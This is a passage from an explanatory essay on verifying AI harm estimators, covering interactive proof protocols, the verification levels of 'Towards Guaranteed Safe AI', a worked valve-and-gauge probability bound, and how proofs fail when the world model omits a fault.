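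Other protocols relax the conditions. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) covers a much wider range of claims by assuming that the prover can't break standard cryptography. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* studies honest provers that run in time polynomial in $N$, which is still too slow for 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) also lets the verifier request samples from a chosen part of the distribution.

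These verifiers can all sample from the distribution in question, but our examiner can sample only from the network, not from the posterior. *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (2013) suggests a way around this in principle. Its protocol lets a verifier with limited computing power obtain samples and their approximate probabilities from an untrusted prover, if the distribution comes from choosing uniformly from a set whose membership is easy to check. A posterior has this form if the simulator is fast. The set consists of all random inputs that make the simulator produce the observed data, and the examiner can check any input by running the simulator. But the protocol requires a prover with unlimited computing power, and a real developer trains a network because its computing power is limited.

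### Proofs and the models behind them

Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of verifying an AI system from Level 0 to Level 10 by the strength of the guarantee each provides. The last column of the table applies their ranking to the harm estimator.

| Level | What the verifier provides | What the examiner would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | Nothing measurable |
| 1–3 | Increasingly systematic tests | An error rate for similar questions |
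| 4–5 | Automated search for failures, from outside or using internal states | Examples of unsafe passes, if the search finds any |
| 6–7 | Coverage of every input if the search runs forever | No limit at any stopping point |
| 8 | A formula for how much a finite search has left uncovered | How much remains to be checked |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure | A limit that holds now |
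| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check | A limit that people can verify by reading |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", which has Bengio among its core authors, says that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. An argument that a network becomes accurate with unlimited computation resembles Level 6, although the paper defines "guaranteed safe" broadly enough to include asymptotic guarantees. Level 8 would at least make the shortfall visible. After a trillion random probes of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, the formula would show that nearly all of them were still uncovered.

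A proof at Level 9 can cover a vast number of hypotheses at once. Suppose an action can cause harm only if a certain valve is stuck open, and each hypothesis consists of 100 yes-or-no parts, one of which is whether that valve is stuck open. A pressure gauge shows a normal reading, which has a probability of at most 10⁻¹² if the valve is stuck open. The products of prior and likelihood for all 2⁹⁹ open-valve hypotheses therefore sum to at most 10⁻¹². If the examiner has found a single harmless hypothesis with a product of 0.03, the probability of harm is at most 10⁻¹²/0.03, or about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The examiner doesn't need to search the open-valve hypotheses, because the gauge reading bounds them all together.

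The examiner doesn't need to trust whoever found this proof. Finding a proof may take great skill or computing power, but checking it only means confirming that each step follows from the earlier ones. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do this, so people need to understand only the checker, not the AI system or the proof. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify partly because each could verify the others' actions. But someone still has to find the proof, and the likelihoods have to be simple enough to reason about. If they come from another neural network, as Bengio and colleagues suggested for the Scientist AI in 2025, an inequality like the one for the valve may be very hard to prove.

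A proof also holds only for its world model. Suppose real gauges stick at a normal reading once in 10,000 times, and the model leaves this out. The likelihood of the reading given an open valve is then about 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻¹², and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.003 on the probability of harm, which is above the guardrail's threshold. Every step of the original proof is still correct. This gauge failure is another theory B, this time left out by the people who wrote the model.

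Dalrymple and colleagues discuss building a world model by training a network, such as a GFlowNet, to approximate the posterior over theories. They place this approach at Level 2 on their 0-to-5 scale for world models, or Level 4 if the model passes additional checks. If the network has missed a theory that predicts harm, a proof based on its world model can be valid and still fail to cover that harm.

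Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan proved safe with the model is actually safe with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon=0.001$, this bound is 37% for 1,000 steps and 99% for ten. They therefore suggest letting a system run only for a limited time before someone verifies it again, and monitoring it for signs that the model is wrong. But the examiner has to estimate $\epsilon$ from evidence about the world, because it can't be derived from the proof, and a rare fault like the stuck gauge may not appear in that evidence until it causes harm.
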